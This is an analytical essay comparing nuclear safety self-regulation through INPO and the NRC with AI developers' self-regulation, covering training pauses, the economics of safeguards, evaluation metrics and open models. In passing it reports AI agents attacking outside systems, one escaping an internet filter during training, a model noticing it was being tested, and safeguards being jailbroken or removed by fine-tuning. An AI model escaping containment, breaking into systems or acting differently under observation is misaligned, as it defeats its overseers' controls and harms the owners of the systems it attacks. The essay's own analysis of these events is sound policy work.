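If a three-month pause costs an AI developer $1 billion in delay and saves it $2 billion in expected losses, the pause is worth making. But if pausing alone also moves $3 billion of business to a rival facing the same choice, neither developer will pause, although each would be $1 billion better off if both did. For a local monopoly, the business lost to rivals (*m*) is close to zero.

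Competition alone does not ruin self-regulation, because INPO survived it. The reactors that Hausman studied became safer under owners that sold power in open markets. This is probably because electricity is the same whoever makes it. A reactor that closes for repairs loses a few weeks of output, then goes back to selling everything it produces at the market price, so *m* stays small. An AI developer that finishes a model three months late may find that its customers have built their products around a competitor's model. Trout calls this "an existential race to capture market share" and thinks it distorts how developers spend their research money.

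### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. When a company has a large lead, *m* is small, because its customers have nowhere better to go.

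Anthropic defended itself by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is reasonable, and any developer could make it. It is also the clearest evidence that competition weakens self-regulation in AI, because it comes from a company that had made caution part of its identity and put the promise in writing.

Events later that year are evidence against this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

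In late September, OpenAI went further and stopped training its most capable models, as well as any testing or use that gave them access to tools. AP linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards.

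These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without agreement from its rivals. But each came after the company's own models had broken into outside systems or escaped their limits, when another incident would have been unusually damaging (in the model's terms, *b* had risen). The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. The industry did not stop together in September either. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's announcement.

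Utilities stop to investigate after trouble at their own plants, but INPO also got them to act on trouble at other companies' plants. A comparable test for AI would be whether a developer pauses because of a rival's incident.

A rule that applied to every leading developer would reduce *m* more than any promise could, because no customer could move to a company that was still training. Agreeing to slow down carries antitrust risk, so developers cannot easily write such a rule themselves, and closing this gap depends mostly on governments.

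### Which safeguards pay for themselves

A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $960,000 a day. If an INPO team finds a worn pump before it fails, the owner may avoid both an emergency and several days of lost sales. INPO's Jeff Place told E&E News that costs come down when companies help one another improve, though he admitted this "may sound counterintuitive". INPO can therefore present many of its demands as good for business.

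Safety measures at nuclear plants are most profitable when they also improve reliability. The financial incentive to prevent rare disasters is weaker. A higher sea wall doesn't produce more electricity, and the owner of Davis-Besse postponed an inspection that would have reduced the plant's output.

Trout makes a similar distinction for industry in general. A seller whose faulty product harms its buyers loses customers and also faces liability, but customers have much less reason to leave when an accident harms strangers. AI developers should therefore do well at preventing errors that annoy their users and badly at preventing harm to everyone else.

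Methods that researchers develop to make AI models behave as intended can also make them better products. In 2022, OpenAI used one such method to train a small model to follow instructions, and found that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Every large developer adopted a similar method.

Filters against dangerous requests raise a developer's costs, but few customers will pay extra for a model that refuses to help somebody else make a weapon. In 2025, Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of attempts to get around one model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters also led the model to refuse slightly more harmless requests and required 23.7 percent more computing power, which would add $237 million a year for a developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models. Such costs can fall quickly,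 and Anthropic described a much cheaper version in early 2026.

The last column of the table is a judgment about whether a developer would adopt each safeguard for profit alone.

| Safeguard | What the developer gains | What it costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions and make fewer errors | Satisfied customers | Training time and human feedback | Usually |
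| Protecting model weights from theft | Keeps its technology from rivals | Security staff and slower research | Partly |
| Containing agents during internal tests | Fewer break-ins and lawsuits | Slower experiments | Partly |
| Filtering requests for help with weapons | Less risk of scandal or suspension | Computing power and some wrongly refused requests | Rarely |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Early warning of a disaster | Expert staff and a later launch | Rarely |
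| Pausing training | Time to fix safeguards | Delay and lost customers | Almost never, unless an incident has just occurred |

Wang and colleagues gave developers low scores for protecting their weights, even though developers have a commercial reason to do so. Developers' secrecy may explain part of the low scores. Developers may also care more about theft by a competitor than about theft by a foreign government, which is much harder to prevent.

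Outsiders can make more of these safeguards profitable for developers. After researchers got around one safeguard, the government suspended Claude Fable 5, which cost Anthropic two weeks of sales. If officials, insurers and large customers responded predictably to weak safeguards, a developer could compare the cost of a filter with the cost of a similar loss of sales. Joint funding would help with safety research, since rivals can copy much of what one developer pays for.

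### How to tell a good developer from a bad one

The average American nuclear plant is about 42 years old, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, a report for CNN. Inspectors have had decades to learn which signs come before trouble. One of the NRC's indicators counts unplanned emergency shutdowns over the previous year:

rate = 7,000 × shutdowns ÷ hours of operation

A reactor with two such shutdowns in 8,000 hours scores 1.75, and the agency pays closer attention to any reactor that scores above 3. Every plant reports the number the same way, so an inspector can compare one plant with another, or with its own record from ten years ago.

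Evaluators of AI models have nothing as settled, partly because a model has no single level of ability. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can do more if its user lets it make repeated attempts, reason for longer or use tools. For example, a model that finds a working cyberattack in 1 percent of its attempts has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report success rates of 1 percent and 63 percent for the same model.

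Laws that use the amount of computing in training to decide which models are dangerous have the same problem. Ansari estimates that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing when people use it, so the second model could escape a rule written for the first.

Rare failures are hard to measure too. If an evaluator runs *n* tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the model might still fail 0.3 percent of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses.

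Even that calculation assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. People at a nuclear plant can change their behavior for inspectors, but the reactor behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

Finally, nobody can yet check which measures predict an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Reactor indicators gain credibility as years of data accumulate, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so a test may become too easy or lose its relevance before evaluators know whether it predicted anything useful.

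Much of this gap concerns the models, and evaluators could avoid some of it by measuring the companies instead, much as INPO does. An AI inspectorate could count how often agents escape containment per thousand hours of testing, how many incidents a developer discovers before outsiders do, and how long the developer takes to trace them. OpenAI took four days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face, and tracing time would mean much the same for any developer and any model.

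Such indicators could still miss a serious danger, as the figures on output and shutdowns did at Davis-Besse. They would also need frequent revision. Victor wrote in the Los Angeles Times that any analysis of AI risk has to stay "fluid as the technology changes". Revising the indicators would make it harder to compare a company's grades over time.

### Newcomers, open models and China

Before INPO opened, it could list every company it needed, because a reactor takes years to build, requires a licence and stands on a publicly known site. A serious AI developer can appear much faster. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and three years later it was one of the six signatories of the White House Accord.

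Openly released models are a bigger problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or count them. An industry body also cannot punish the people who hold copies by suspending their membership, because they have none.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI while people use it, and concluded that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. But most of that evidence comes from large commercial providers, and users who run a model themselves can avoid controls that depend on a provider. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a powerful state running its own models.

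Chinese companies make many of the best open models. In September 2026, the phone maker Xiaomi claimed that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis, slightly more than two other Chinese models. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model, scored 58. One index cannot show how dangerous a model is, but based on these scores, a body of American developers would probably cover the most capable models and miss several that were not far behind.

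That would still be useful, because new dangers would probably appear first in the members' models, giving everyone else some time to prepare. Members could also agree to test what a model can do without its safeguards before they publish its weights. But if every rival outside the body can reach the same level a year later, members have less to gain from a long delay.

Reactor operators have worked together across political divides. The World Association of Nuclear Operators included Soviet operators from its founding in 1989, and Place told E&E News that INPO had helped bring a new type of reactor into service in China. Hatz describes research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. It found that complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI safety methods, which developers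 guard as trade secrets, seem likely to present the same difficulty.

Victor observes that the United States and China dominate AI development, so a successful American body would need only one major foreign partner at first. Offshore oil had many more operators to organise. But China's cooperation would be hard to secure, because a Chinese developer has no reason to fear an American regulator and may gain customers whenever its American rivals slow down.

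### The nuclear start-ups that stayed outside INPO

A dispute inside the nuclear industry is a rare test of how much INPO depends on the kind of company it was built for. Dozens of firms, many started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, now want to build new types of reactor. The Energy Department selected several for a pilot programme that aimed to have at least three new reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. POWER Magazine's *From Pilot to Launch* (2026) lists ten companies, although E&E News counted nine. By April, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

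The newcomers had several reasons for not committing to INPO. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told E&E News that a business will question anything that does not contribute directly to its profits. Established utilities have seen INPO help keep their reactors running, but a start-up without an operating reactor has not, and may regard INPO as more red tape. An adviser to the start-up Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small commercial reactors, and that INPO's methods would need careful adaptation.

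That last objection has some merit. INPO designed its inspections for large plants with hundreds of employees, and it has set up a committee through which newcomers can influence how it works. The start-ups were also less hostile than the figure of one in nine suggests. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme within the year, and three others, including Aalo, said they might take part in INPO's programmes. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies, some of them outside the pilot.

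Since then, new reactors have started up faster than their developers have joined INPO. Antares Nuclear achieved a chain reaction in Idaho on 4 June and Valar Atomics did so in Utah later that month, according to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*. Neither had answered E&E News's questions about INPO. A company from the successor programme followed, and then Aalo, whose reactor was the fourth to meet the deadline, according to *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026). These are small test reactors, and many run at little or no power. Idaho National Laboratory announced 13 more projects in August (*NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy*, 2026).

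TerraPower, which is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming, announced on 21 July that it had become the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower was never in the pilot programme, and none of the pilot companies appears to have joined INPO since April.

TerraPower and the pilot companies probably differ more because of who authorises their reactors than because of attitude. TerraPower has an NRC construction permit and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. It will then need property insurance, which for existing plants means joining NEIL and therefore INPO. The Energy Department authorises the pilot reactors under an executive order of May 2025, which lets it do so for reactors that do not sell power. The pilot companies can therefore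 run their reactors without entering the system that ties utilities to INPO.

Shared reputation has not been enough to persuade the start-ups to join, though Place told Nuclear News in January that an accident at a newcomer's plant would hurt the whole industry's reputation. The start-ups have fewer reactors to lose than the older companies but benefit from the good name those companies spent decades rebuilding, so the industry again has the free-rider problem it is supposed to have solved.

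Some start-ups will soon have to decide whether to join INPO. In October, the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from the Energy Department's test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. If a start-up gets a licence and sells power without joining INPO, that will show that the link between insurance and membership is weaker than it looks.

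### Fewer government inspections

Meanwhile, the NRC is inspecting the established plants less. On 25 March 2026, its commissioners approved changes that, together with other savings, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A commissioner's voting record, published by the NRC, puts the previous level at 2,012 hours a year at each site, down from 2,165 in 2000. A 38 percent cut from 2,012 would leave about 1,250 hours.

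Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) estimates that security inspections face a larger cut, of about half. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) explains that by 2028, plants will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will observe.

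Before the vote, NRC official Jeremy Groom argued that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning found few problems because plants had learned to manage these areas well. An unnamed colleague told Nilsen that NRC inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The colleague did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought the agency would overlook more problems.

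The low number of inspection findings that Groom cites could mean that inspections are unnecessary, or that they work, since a plant that expects an inspection may fix its faults beforehand. The cuts may help show which is true. If the plants' performance doesn't decline, INPO and the owners' own interests can probably do more to keep plants safe than the NRC assumed. If it does, the inspectors were preventing problems that never appeared in their reports.

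The agency is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. On 17 November, the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule ends the committee's regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

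These changes make INPO more important but less secure. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator, and compared the situation with Japan's before Fukushima. That goes too far for now, because the NRC still has inspectors at every plant and the power to close one. But INPO has always been able to rely on a regulator that knew enough to tell when a utility was making excuses, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

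In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC to justify its changes. One of their questions was what decline in performance would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had removed.
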